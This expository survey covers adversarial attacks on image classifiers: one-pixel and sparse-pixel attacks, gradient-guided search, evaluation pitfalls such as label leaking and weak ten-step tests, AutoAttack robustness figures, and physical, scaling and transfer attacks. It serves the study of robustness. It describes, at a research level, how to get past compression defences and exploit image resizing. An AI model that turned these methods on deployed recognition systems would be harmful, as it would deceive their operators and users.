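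On the small pictures, such pixels are easy to find. Random search, which tried random colours at random positions, fooled two of the networks on 49.7% and 41.7% of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures. On the third network, VGG16, its success rate was only 15.6%, compared with 63.5% for differential evolution. Su and colleagues didn't run this comparison on ImageNet, where it would have helped show whether effective pixels are rare or just hard to find.

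### How much one pixel can do

A better search would not fully remove the effect of image size. In the linear model with weights of about 1/√n, changing one pixel moves its three color values by up to 1 each, so it can shift the score by roughly 3/√n. That is 0.054 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0077 on ImageNet, a sevenfold drop.

Changing k pixels shifts the score by about 3k/√n. To shift it equally far, an attacker would need to change seven times as many pixels on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. But a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture has 49 times as many pixels, so the share of the picture that changes would be only a seventh as large. On this estimate, attacking a larger picture requires changing more pixels but a smaller share of the picture.

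One-pixel attacks are easier to reconcile with the linear explanation than Su and colleagues suggest. They argue that if changing one pixel is enough, the accumulation of many small changes might not be needed to explain why networks are so sensitive. But in a linear model, a large change to one pixel can have the same effect as small changes to many. Changing a pixel's three color values by 158 levels each shifts the score as far as changing 474 values of similar weight by one level each.

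### Changing the same share of the picture

One pixel is 0.098% of a CIFAR-10 picture. The same share of a 224 × 224 picture is 49 pixels, close to the 50-pixel budget in a 2026 paper. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested several attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with budgets of k = 20, 50 and 100 pixels. It introduces gradient-guided random search, which uses the network's gradients to choose pixels, and compares it with sparse random search, an older attack that needs only the network's outputs.

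At k = 50, a standard ResNet-50 had a robust accuracy of 3.3% under the gradient-guided attack and 5.3% under sparse random search. XCiT, a transformer trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, had 26.4% and 40.3%. Three convolutional networks with similar training fell between the two, with 4.0% to 7.7% under the gradient-guided attack.

ImageNet classifiers are very vulnerable when the attacker may change 0.1% of the picture. A ResNet-50 labels about three quarters of ImageNet pictures correctly, so even the attack without gradients must have fooled it on more than nine in ten of those. By comparison, changing one pixel fooled the CIFAR-10 networks on at most a third of the pictures.

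The study has no one-pixel results for CIFAR-10, but it does include small budgets. These are its figures for standard networks, with an earlier version of the gradient-guided attack in the first row:

| Pixels changed | Share of the picture | Robust accuracy, gradient-guided | Robust accuracy, no gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 3 | 0.29% | 21.8% | 22.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 | 0.49% | 6.0% | 6.8% |
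| CIFAR-10, 10 | 0.98% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, 20 | 0.04% | 17.2% | 20.0% |
| ImageNet, 50 | 0.10% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| ImageNet, 100 | 0.20% | 0.9% | 1.7% |

Changing twenty pixels on ImageNet does about as much damage as changing three on CIFAR-10. The match is even closer after accounting for mistakes the networks make without an attack. Assuming typical accuracies of 75% on ImageNet and 95% on CIFAR-10, both networks still recognise about 23% of the pictures they labelled correctly before the attack. The ratio of 20 to 3 is close to the factor of seven from the linear estimate.

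That agreement may be partly luck, because other pairs of networks give different ratios. One robustly trained CIFAR-10 network kept 22.5% accuracy with 10 changed pixels, and an ImageNet counterpart kept 20.3% with 20. The CIFAR-10 version of XCiT fell to 8.5% with 20 changed pixels, while the ImageNet version still had 14.5% with 100. The ImageNet networks in these pairs needed more pixels, but nothing suggests that they needed close to 49 times as many.

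Allowing the attacker to change the same fraction of pixels in both pictures also gives them an advantage on the larger one. Suppose we enlarge a CIFAR-10 picture by copying pixels, as Shafahi and colleagues did with digits, until it is seven times as wide and as tall. Each original pixel becomes a block of 49. An attacker who can change 50 pixels can recolour a whole block, which reproduces any one-pixel attack, or scatter the changes across the picture and give each pixel a different colour. There are 1,024 ways to choose one pixel on CIFAR-10 and more than 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose 50 on ImageNet.

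The attacks and networks also differ. Unlike the one-pixel attack, gradient-guided search needs white-box access. This matters little for the standard ResNet-50, where sparse random search came close to gradient-guided search without that access, using 10,000 queries, a quarter of the one-pixel attack's maximum. No ImageNet network in these experiments was attacked with both one pixel and fifty.

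### Proposing pixels and checking them

An attacker who can change 50 pixels can't try every combination. Sparse random search starts with k randomly chosen pixels and gives each an extreme colour. At each step it swaps some of them for other random pixels, and keeps the swap only if the network's loss changes in the direction the attacker wants. It replaces many pixels per step at first, and only one or two near the end.

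Gradient-guided random search keeps this scheme but uses the gradient to guide its choice of swaps. It tracks the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the other labels, and succeeds once the margin falls below zero. It uses the margin's gradient to predict how far changing each pixel could lower the margin. For example, if a pixel has colour (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and the gradient there is (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2), the largest predicted drop comes from raising red to 1 and lowering green and blue to 0. That drop is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.47.

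The attack draws new pixels at random, slightly favoring those with larger predictions. A pixel whose prediction is four standard deviations above average is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. For pixels to remove, where predictions are more reliable, the preference is much stronger, and the same difference makes a pixel about 55 times as likely to be drawn. The attack doesn't propose any pixel again until it has accepted a swap, unless it runs out of untried pixels.

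The attack then runs the network on the picture with each proposed swap and keeps the swap only if the margin has fallen. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that this check matters more than any other part of the design. When the attack accepted every proposal, accuracy under attack was 27.3% instead of 3.3% for the standard ResNet-50, and 43.7% instead of 26.4% for XCiT.

The study counts a backward pass, which computes the gradient, as twice the work of running the network once. A gradient-guided step therefore takes three times as much computation as a step of sparse random search, and both attacks took 10,000 steps. The extra computation could explain part of the small difference between 3.3% and 5.3% on the ResNet-50.

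### Why the gradient picks the wrong pixels

Gradients predict the effect of a change more accurately within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 than in a sparse attack, which may take a pixel from black to white. For a single pixel, the study bounds the error in this prediction by λ‖v‖²/2, where v is the change to the pixel's colour and λ measures how quickly the gradient changes. Making v 32 times as long multiplies the predicted effect by 32, but can multiply the error by about 1,000.

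On ImageNet, the prediction errors are large enough to mislead an attacker. The researchers paused the search on two robustly trained networks and looked at the 0.1% of unused pixels that were predicted to lower the margin most. On average, changing one of these pixels should have lowered the margin by 0.07 to 0.08, but it raised the margin by 0.02 to 0.05, which helps the defender. The pixels with the largest gradients were also where the network behaved least linearly.

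On the four robustly trained ImageNet networks, the predicted ranking of new pixels correlated only weakly with their true ranking (0.06 to 0.12), and on the standard ResNet-50 the correlation was slightly negative. Predictions for removing a pixel that the attack had already changed were far better, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.65 on the robust networks and 0.43 on the standard one.

The size of the image adds to the problem. On the robust convolutional networks for ImageNet, a few pixels had predictions far above all the others. If the attack followed the ranking only somewhat more closely, it would in effect keep choosing among about two of the roughly 50,000 pixels. On CIFAR-10 the predictions were more even, and the same setting left the attack hundreds of pixels to choose from.

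This weakens the linear estimate of how much one pixel can change the network's output. The estimate may describe a pixel's average influence reasonably well, but the gradient for a particular picture poorly predicts which pixel will fool the network.

It also makes sparse attacks hard to evaluate. The usual test had been sparse-AutoAttack, which runs sparse random search and two versions of sparse PGD, a method that follows gradients and accepts every step. It counts a picture as broken if any of the three succeeds, which helps because one attack can work where another fails. For example, a CIFAR-10 network trained against sparse PGD kept a robust accuracy of 75% under that attack, but sparse random search cut it to 35%. On the standard ResNet-50 at k = 50, sparse-AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy to 2.6%, which is not significantly better than the gradient-guided attack's 3.3%. On XCiT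 it lowered robust accuracy to 28.4%, slightly worse than the gradient-guided attack's 26.4%.

### Searching for the fewest changes

A different approach is to look for the smallest number of changes that fools the network, without fixing k in advance. Gradient methods can't minimise an ordinary count, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value changes and is flat everywhere else. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced it with a smooth one, in which a change of size d to a value counts as

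d² / (d² + σ), with σ = 0.001

An unchanged value counts as 0. A change of 0.01 counts as 0.09, and a change of 0.5 as 0.996, so the total is close to the number of changed values when all the changes are large. The attack adds this total, divided by the number of input values, to a penalty that applies as long as the network gives the correct label.

Used alone, the smooth count tends to produce thousands of tiny changes, so after each step σ-zero resets to zero every change smaller than a threshold. It raises the threshold when the picture fools the network and lowers it otherwise, so the attack alternates between fooling the network and removing unnecessary changes.

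The median number of changed values was 5 for both a standard ImageNet network, whose pictures have about 150,000 values, and a standard CIFAR-10 network, whose pictures have 3,072. These medians make ImageNet networks look easier to fool than they are, because Cinà and colleagues counted pictures that the network already misclassified as needing no change. For two robustly trained ImageNet networks the median was zero, so they had mislabelled at least half of the pictures before the attack began.

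Changing at most 24 values was enough for 82.6% of the ImageNet pictures and 99.2% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. If the ImageNet network misclassified a quarter of its pictures before the attack, the attack fooled it on roughly 77% of the rest. A similar correction hardly changes the CIFAR-10 figure. As with whole pixels, the ImageNet network is harder to fool with a given number of changes, even though 24 values are a far smaller share of its input.

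σ-zero counts each colour value separately. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, argue for counting whole pixels, as Carlini and Wagner did. Their smooth count first adds up the squared changes to a pixel's three colours, so that the pixel counts about once however many of them change.

Whether a test limits the number of changed values or changed pixels can affect which attack looks strongest. Cinà and colleagues limited values and gave the gradient attacks 1,000 steps, and σ-zero beat the competing fixed-budget attacks on 17 of 18 combinations of network and dataset. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* limited pixels and allowed 10,000 steps. In that test, σ-zero matched the gradient-guided attack on two ImageNet networks but left XCiT with 37.2% accuracy, about 11 points more than the gradient-guided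 attack did.

### Faster one-pixel searches and uneven tests

Researchers have also tried to reduce the time and number of queries that the one-pixel attack itself needs. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes several such methods among 32 studies published between 2017 and early 2026. RISOPA combines evolutionary search with gradient information and runs up to 57 times as fast as differential evolution, but it needs partial access to the model. OPPSLA searches for a short program that generates attacks, and uses about a third of the queries. CriPI looks for critical pixels one after another and takes about a minute per picture, but it works only at low resolution. OPA4HR, a method for high-resolution pictures, roughly halves the number of queries.

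If the 16% success rate on ImageNet is largely due to the small search budget, methods like these should raise it. The published results make this hard to check. Morshed and colleagues warn that the success rates are not comparable, because the studies used different datasets, networks, goals and search settings. Most of the studies used small or simple datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Few reported running time or the number of queries, and only two released their complete code.

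The review similarly gives differential evolution a success rate of 42% to 71% on "CIFAR-10, ImageNet" as if this were one result, but elsewhere puts the ImageNet figure at around 16%. It attributes the fall from 68% to 16% to larger inputs and richer features, although the two experiments also used different images, networks and numbers of runs.

Morshed and colleagues found no study that measured how well vision transformers resist one-pixel attacks. These networks divide a picture into patches before processing it, which might weaken the effect of a single pixel. Results for XCiT, a vision transformer, are consistent with that idea. It labels about 72% of unperturbed ImageNet pictures correctly, and it still recognised about 37% of those when a gradient-guided attack changed 50 pixels. A robustly trained ResNet-50 labels 56% correctly, and it still recognised only about 12% of those under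 the same attack. But the two networks were also trained differently, so the patches may not be the reason.

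## What counts as a successful attack when there are a thousand labels?

An untargeted attack on ImageNet succeeds if it changes the predicted label from one breed of dog to another, and the usual measures count that the same as changing it from a dog to a lorry. ImageNet has about 130 labels for dogs and their relatives, which gives an untargeted attack many easy ways to succeed. CIFAR-10 has only one label for dogs, so an attack there has to get a dog classified as something else, such as a cat or a deer. In speech recognition, researchers can measure partial success by counting the wrong words in a transcript.

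Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, measured how often attacks produce a wrong label that is close to the correct one. They took 19,025 pictures that seven networks all labelled correctly, used one network to compute perturbations toward a random wrong label, and tested the perturbed pictures on the other six. Among the perturbations that transferred, 71% produced a label that was already in the network's top five for the original picture. About 85% of the attacked canines became another canine, although a wrong label drawn at random would be a canine only 13% of the time. About half of the attacked cats stayed within the cat family, which has only 13 labels.

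These figures describe transferred perturbations, which rarely produce the label the attacker chose. A white-box attacker can usually reach a distant label, as Carlini and Wagner did on Inception v3. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reported only targeted attacks on ImageNet to avoid counting confusions between breeds as successes. Targeted attacks are harder to achieve, so they test a defence less strictly. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) point out in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* that a network that resists randomly chosen targets may still fail against an attacker who accepts any wrong label.

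### Scoring the same outputs in different ways

Suppose a network sees a picture of a beagle. The attacker's random target is "teapot", and the label the network considers least likely is "container ship". Here are five invented outputs for attacked copies of the picture:

| The network's five top labels, in order | Wrong first label | "Beagle" not in top five | Random target reached | Least likely label reached |
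|---|---|---|---|---|
| beagle, foxhound, basset, bloodhound, whippet | no | no | no | no |
| foxhound, beagle, basset, bloodhound, whippet | yes | no | no | no |
| foxhound, basset, bloodhound, whippet, saluki | yes | yes | no | no |
| teapot, beagle, cup, foxhound, basset | yes | no | yes | no |
| container ship, liner, dock, lifeboat, crane | yes | yes | no | yes |
| **Success rate** | **80%** | **40%** | **20%** | **20%** |

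Top-1 accuracy requires the correct label to come first, while top-5 accuracy only requires it to be among the first five. Top-5 accuracy counts many confusions between breeds as correct, but it doesn't measure how bad a mistake is. The third output fails the top-5 test even though all five labels are for dogs, while the fourth passes even though its top label for a beagle is "teapot".

The choice between top-1 and top-5 accuracy can change how two attacks compare. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports results for a normally trained Inception v3 with a budget of 16/255. Top-1 accuracy was 29.5% after a single step toward the least likely label and 25.9% after repeated steps away from the correct label, so the two attacks look about equally strong by that measure. But top-5 accuracy was 57.2% after the first attack and 28.8% after the second, because the single step often pushed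 the correct label down only a few places, while the repeated steps usually pushed it out of the top five.

Under a targeted attack, the network's accuracy and the attacker's success rate don't have to add up to 100%, because the network can give a wrong label that isn't the target. If all five outputs in the table came from attacks aimed at "teapot", both would be 20%.

### Which pictures count

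Suppose the smallest changes that make a network err on five pictures are 0, 0.5, 1, 3 and 6 grey levels per value. The first is zero because the network mislabels that picture without any attack. With a budget of 2 grey levels, the attack fools two of the four correctly labelled pictures, a success rate of 50%. If the mislabelled picture also counts as a success, the rate is three out of five, or 60%. Robust accuracy is 40%, because two of the five pictures keep their correct label.

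The median smallest perturbation is 2 grey levels for the four correctly labelled pictures and 1 for all five. The median doesn't depend on a chosen budget, but it also doesn't reflect extreme values. It would be the same if the last picture needed 60 grey levels instead of 6.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports an experiment that perturbed 1,000 pictures to fool one Inception v3 network and tested them on a second, trained separately. When the attack took repeated steps toward the least likely label, only 13% of the pictures that fooled the first network also fooled the second. The second network's error rate on all 1,000 perturbed pictures was 32%, but such a network mislabels about 22% of unperturbed pictures, so most of those errors probably had nothing to do with the attack.

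Most ImageNet studies attack only a sample of pictures, often 1,000, to save computation. To see how much the choice of sample matters, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, drew 1,000 of the same 19,025 pictures at random, 10,000 times. Transfer success differed by up to 12.5 percentage points between draws, and the average ℓ∞ size of the perturbations differed by up to 8/255, the entire usual budget for CIFAR-10.

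They attribute this to fragile pictures. About half of the 19,025 pictures got a different label from at least one network after ordinary noise or a change of contrast, without any attack. Pictures were also easier to attack when the network's top two labels had close scores.

The 12.5-point gap is an extreme, though, and chance alone would produce one of about that size. For a success rate near 50%, the standard error with 1,000 pictures is about 1.6 points, and the highest and lowest of 10,000 random draws are typically almost eight standard errors apart. A single study that picks its pictures at random should usually get a success rate within about 3 points of the rate for the full set. Fragile pictures matter more when the pictures aren't chosen at random, for example when researchers keep only those that a network labels confidently. Comparing two attacks on the same pictures avoids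 much of the problem.

### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found a network that did better on attacked pictures than on clean ones. They had trained Inception v3 on batches in which they replaced half of the pictures with perturbed versions. One network trained on the fast gradient sign method, and another on single steps toward the least likely label. Each then faced the same attack it had trained on, with these top-1 accuracies:

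| Attack used for training and testing | Clean | ε = 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step to the least likely label | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" calls a label "leaked" if the network classifies the perturbed picture correctly when the attack used the true label, but incorrectly when it didn't. The paper's explanation is that the fast gradient sign method computes the perturbation from the correct label in one step, which produces a pattern simple enough for the network to learn. The network can then identify the label partly from the perturbation instead of the picture.

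Label leaking disappeared when Kurakin and his co-authors used attacks that don't need the true label, or attacks that take repeated steps, whose results are probably too varied for the network to recognise. An older MNIST network also leaked labels, but on only 79 of 10,000 test images, and the errors the attack caused mostly hid the effect. They therefore recommend replacing the true label with the one the network predicts, or stepping toward another label.

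*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this account. It reports the same effect even when the attack isn't given the true labels, and suggests that training on single-step attacks can change the loss surface so that a step along the gradient lowers the loss instead of raising it. Under either explanation, the high accuracy means that the attack has stopped working, not that the network is robust.

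The second row of the table is nearly as misleading, though it looks more believable. When the attacker took repeated steps toward the least likely label at 16/255, a network trained this way kept only 1.5% accuracy, compared with 0.7% for one without adversarial training.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Mądry and colleagues had trained fairly robust networks for small images by using PGD during training. Kannan and colleagues tried the same approach on ImageNet, training Inception v3 on a mixture of clean and perturbed pictures, and reached an accuracy of only 3.9% under attack. They then added a penalty for differences between the logits of a clean picture and those of its perturbed copy:

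training loss + λ · (average squared distance between Z(x) and Z(x + δ))

Adversarial logit pairing trains the network to give a clean image and its adversarial version similar scores for every label, not just the same top label. Its reported top-1 accuracy was 27.9%, compared with 1.5% for the best earlier defence in the comparison, and its top-5 accuracy was 55.4%.

These figures assume a white-box attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, who targets a random label or the least likely one. Kannan and colleagues tried several attacks and reported the worst result, but each attack took at most ten steps of at most 2/255, for a total of no more than 20/255. A pixel value that starts at its original level can therefore move the full 16/255 only if no more than one step goes in the wrong direction.

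Engstrom and colleagues kept the budget and the white-box access, targeted random labels, and allowed up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. They also plotted the loss around some test pictures and found that logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier, so gradient descent needed more steps to find the damaging perturbations that still existed.

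Engstrom and colleagues attacked a model released by Kannan and colleagues, who replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased models. The 0.6% therefore doesn't strictly refute the 27.9%, but it leaves little reason to trust a figure based on a ten-step attack.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, provide an independent check on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the dataset. They used the same budget and random targets, and compared a released logit-pairing model with networks they trained themselves:

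| Network | Clean accuracy | 10 steps | 400 steps | 400 steps, worst of 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released logit-pairing model | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Adversarial training | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| Adversarial training with logit pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The released model has the highest accuracy of the models under the short attack but the lowest, by a wide margin, under the long one. Logit pairing barely helped when all the training pictures were perturbed. When half of them were clean, it raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 9.4% to 13.5%, but Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether this gain was real robustness. Accuracy measured under an attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack may lower it further.

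### How robust are ImageNet networks now?

To make weak tests less likely, researchers now mostly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning for each network. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them: an untargeted and a targeted version of PGD with different losses; FAB, a targeted attack that searches for small perturbations; and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. A picture counts toward robust accuracy only if the network labels it correctly under all four. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks, uses this test.

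The strongest CIFAR-10 entry there comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). For ImageNet, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading networks on 1,000 random validation images. The last column below, calculated from the other two figures, gives the share of correctly classified images that AutoAttack caused the network to misclassify.

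| Network | Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 21% |
| Swin-L | ImageNet | 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% | 22% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 60.1% | 24% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 4/255 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 33% |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 4/255 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 41% |

The best CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy is 11 points higher than Swin-L's, but attacks succeed against the two networks at nearly the same rate. The gap therefore comes almost entirely from pictures that Swin-L gets wrong without an attack. The similar success rates don't establish that the networks are equally robust, because ℓ∞ budgets aren't directly comparable across image sizes. The ImageNet robust accuracies are also uncertain by about 3 points either way, because they are based on only 1,000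 pictures.

The 3.9% from 2018 and the later 62.3% come from different tests, so the rise reflects not only progress in defence. The earlier budget of 16/255 was four times as large, which made that test harder. But AutoAttack is much more thorough than ten steps toward a chosen target, and it includes an untargeted attack.

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. A network with an operation called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in its internal features, had a robust accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and would have ranked first on RobustBench. A version of PGD adapted to get around MeanSparse lowered the figure to 73.10%, and the network now ranks second. Further attacks on another defence cut its robust accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%.

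### What adversarial training costs

Adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on clean (unperturbed) pictures than normally trained ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the networks on RobustBench with normally trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. The RobustBench networks' accuracy on clean pictures was lower by an average of 8.5 points on ImageNet and 7.6 points on CIFAR-10. The true ImageNet gap may be larger, because the baselines for some architectures came from an older training recipe. The ten most robust ImageNet networks average 77.9% on clean pictures, while the best normally trained network reaches 91.0%.

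In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, training on single-step attacks lowered clean accuracy by less than one point but gave almost no protection against attacks with repeated steps. Protection against PGD requires running PGD during training, and every attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that a training iteration with ten attack steps takes nine times as much computation as a normal one. In 2018, Kannan and colleagues needed 53 machines, each with one graphics processor, for about six days of training. The four ImageNet networks in the table above were trained with three attack steps, which reduces the computation to roughly four times that of normal training.

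Larger networks tend to be more robust, but the design and training recipe also matter. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) reached a robust accuracy of 50.2% at 4/255 with a network of 28.6 million parameters. The larger ResNet-101 in the table has 44.5 million parameters and reaches 42.2%.

More computation alone seems unlikely to solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best CIFAR-10 network with 300 million synthetic images and beat the previous record by about 3 points. They also trained many smaller networks to estimate how robustness grows with network size, data quantity and data quality. From these results, they predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. The exact figure means little because it is a very long extrapolation from one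 dataset and one family of networks, but it suggests that current methods are far too inefficient.

### When people see the wrong label too

A robust accuracy of 100% may not be a sensible goal, because people may no longer recognise a 32 × 32 pixel image after a perturbation within the 8/255 budget. Three members of Bartoldson's team labelled the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that their best network had mislabelled. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy on all 10,000 attacked images would be about 90%.

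The team counted an image as valid if at least two of four judges (the three people and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model) gave the correct label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network, so the perturbation had in effect changed what the image showed. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

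The panel was small and not very independent, with three judges from the research team, and CIFAR-10 images are hard to recognise even without an attack. But the judges did much better on the clean versions of the same images, so the perturbations caused much of the confusion. The attacked network's high robustness may also matter, because fooling such a network may require changing features that people rely on too. If so, invalid images would be less common in attacks on ordinary networks.

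The share of invalid images on ImageNet at 4/255 could be quite different. Reznik and colleagues studied the related question of whether robust networks there divide pictures into classes as people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks disagreed, such as one the first called a lion and the second a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks in the table matched 48.6% to 51.3% of people's choices on the pictures made with it.

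The average had to be 50%, since exactly one network of each pair could agree with any given choice, so the result shows only that none of the four was clearly closer to people's judgments than the others. A fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures. These networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures are not small perturbations of photographs, so they don't change any robust accuracy figure, but they show that a network can resist small perturbations and still distinguish lions from retrievers differently than people do.

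## How does an attacker reach an image recogniser without its weights?

Most of the attacks described so far use gradients from the network's own weights and place the perturbed values directly at its input. An outsider usually can't do either, so the attacker has to compute the perturbation on a different model or from the target model's outputs, and the perturbation has to survive a camera or a file-processing pipeline. On ImageNet, it is fairly easy for these attacks to cause a wrong label, but much harder to cause a specific label the attacker chose. Still, by 2026 the best attacks made leading commercial systems describe a picture chosen by the attacker, instead of the one shown, more than half the time.

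### From the scene to the network

A camera turns a scene into pixels and usually saves them as a compressed file. The recogniser's software then decompresses the file, resizes the picture, often crops it, and passes the result to the network. An attacker can place a print or an object in front of the camera, alter the file before uploading it, or, if they control the software, set the network's input directly. A perturbation added earlier must survive more of these steps.

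Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack changed the network's input directly, so resizing or cropping could not weaken it. Suppose an attacker changes one pixel of a 1,792 × 1,792 photograph, and the software shrinks the picture to 224 × 224 by averaging each block of 8 × 8 pixels. Changing the pixel by 158 levels moves the block's average by only 158/64, or about 2.5 levels. To get the full effect, the attacker would have to change all 64 pixels. Other scaling methods keep only one pixel per block, so a change in a random position has a 1 in 64 chance of being kept, and cropping may still remove it.

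An attacker who knows the scaling method can exploit it. If the software keeps one pixel in 64, the attacker can control everything the network receives by changing only those pixels, and people will still see mostly the original picture. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) describes attacks in which a picture looks like one thing at full size and another after the software shrinks it.

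Compression mostly discards fine detail, which is where many perturbations lie. *MissClick* (2026) attacked models that find where to click on a screenshot. Ordinary JPEG compression or a slight blur cut untargeted success on one model from 75% to below 21%, and targeted success to below 5%, but the attack had not accounted for either. An attacker who expects compression can apply it when computing the model's output, then calculate the gradient as if compression had changed nothing. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) concludes that attacks adapted in this way have made such defences largely ineffective.

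### Printed and photographed pictures

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues, who had full access to Inception v3, printed perturbed ImageNet pictures on an office printer and photographed them in normal indoor light. They made no attempt to help the perturbations survive printing and photographing. Codes in the corners of each page let software straighten the photograph and cut out the pictures.

The destruction rate is the share of adversarial pictures that regain their correct label after they are printed and photographed. It includes only pictures that the network labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. If an attack fools the network on 50 pictures and 10 of them regain their correct label, the destruction rate is 20%.

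Each test used 102 pictures. In one series, Kurakin and colleagues chose them at random. In the other, they chose pictures on which the attack had already worked and the network was at least 80% confident in its wrong answer.

| Attack | ε | Destroyed, random pictures | Destroyed, chosen pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 16/255 | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 2/255 | 61.1% | 49.5% |
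| Repeated steps away from the correct label | 16/255 | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Repeated steps away from the correct label | 2/255 | 71.7% | 80.8% |
| Repeated steps toward the least likely label | 16/255 | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| Repeated steps toward the least likely label | 2/255 | 82.1% | 93.1% |

The crudest attack survived photography best because repeated steps find subtler patterns that depend on exact pixel values, which a camera doesn't preserve. This probably also explains why the repeated attacks did worse when the pictures were chosen for confident wrong answers, since very high confidence seems to require even finer adjustments.

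The 12.5% is based on only about 50 fooled pictures and slightly overstates how well the perturbations survived. Photographing the unperturbed pictures in that test lowered accuracy on them from 85.3% to 79.8%, so the camera may have caused a few of the remaining errors.

In tests with simulated distortions on 1,000 pictures, changing brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the perturbations from the fast method and from repeated steps away from the correct label. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed as many as 80% to 90% of the perturbations from the repeated attacks.

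*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the test on six ImageNet pictures. Printing destroyed the perturbations from both the fast method and PGD, and the network labelled the photographs correctly. When the attacks accounted for the printer and camera, accuracy on the photographs often fell to zero, with perturbation budgets of at most 16/255. These perturbations worked poorly as digital files, because the attack had optimised them for what the camera would record. Six pictures are too few to establish a success rate, but the result suggests that the perturbations that survived printing in 2016 did so partly because the equipment happened to suit them.

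A flat page photographed from straight ahead is also an easy case. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reserves the term "physically realizable" for attacks that still work from various viewpoints. One way to achieve this is expectation over transformation, which optimises a perturbation for its average effect over many random distortions, such as changes in angle and lighting. Some physical attacks also allow large changes. The best-known early example used printed eyeglass frames to fool face recognition, changing only the pixels of the frames but by a large amount.

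### Transfer between ImageNet networks

An attacker without the weights can compute a perturbation on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers to the target. Early studies of transfer mostly used MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) was the first extensive study on ImageNet and the first to test whether the attacker's chosen label transfers.

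Liu and colleagues used five networks: ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. All five correctly labelled each of the 100 test pictures before the attack. For each picture, Liu and colleagues chose a target label far in meaning from the correct one. With a single surrogate network, most untargeted attacks transferred to the other networks, but targeted attacks almost never did. Perturbations that always produced the target label on their own surrogate did so on another network at most 4% of the time.

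They then optimised against several surrogates at once. For a target t, their attack looks for the δ that minimises

−log( α₁p₁(t) + … + αₖpₖ(t) ) + λ · d(x, x + δ)

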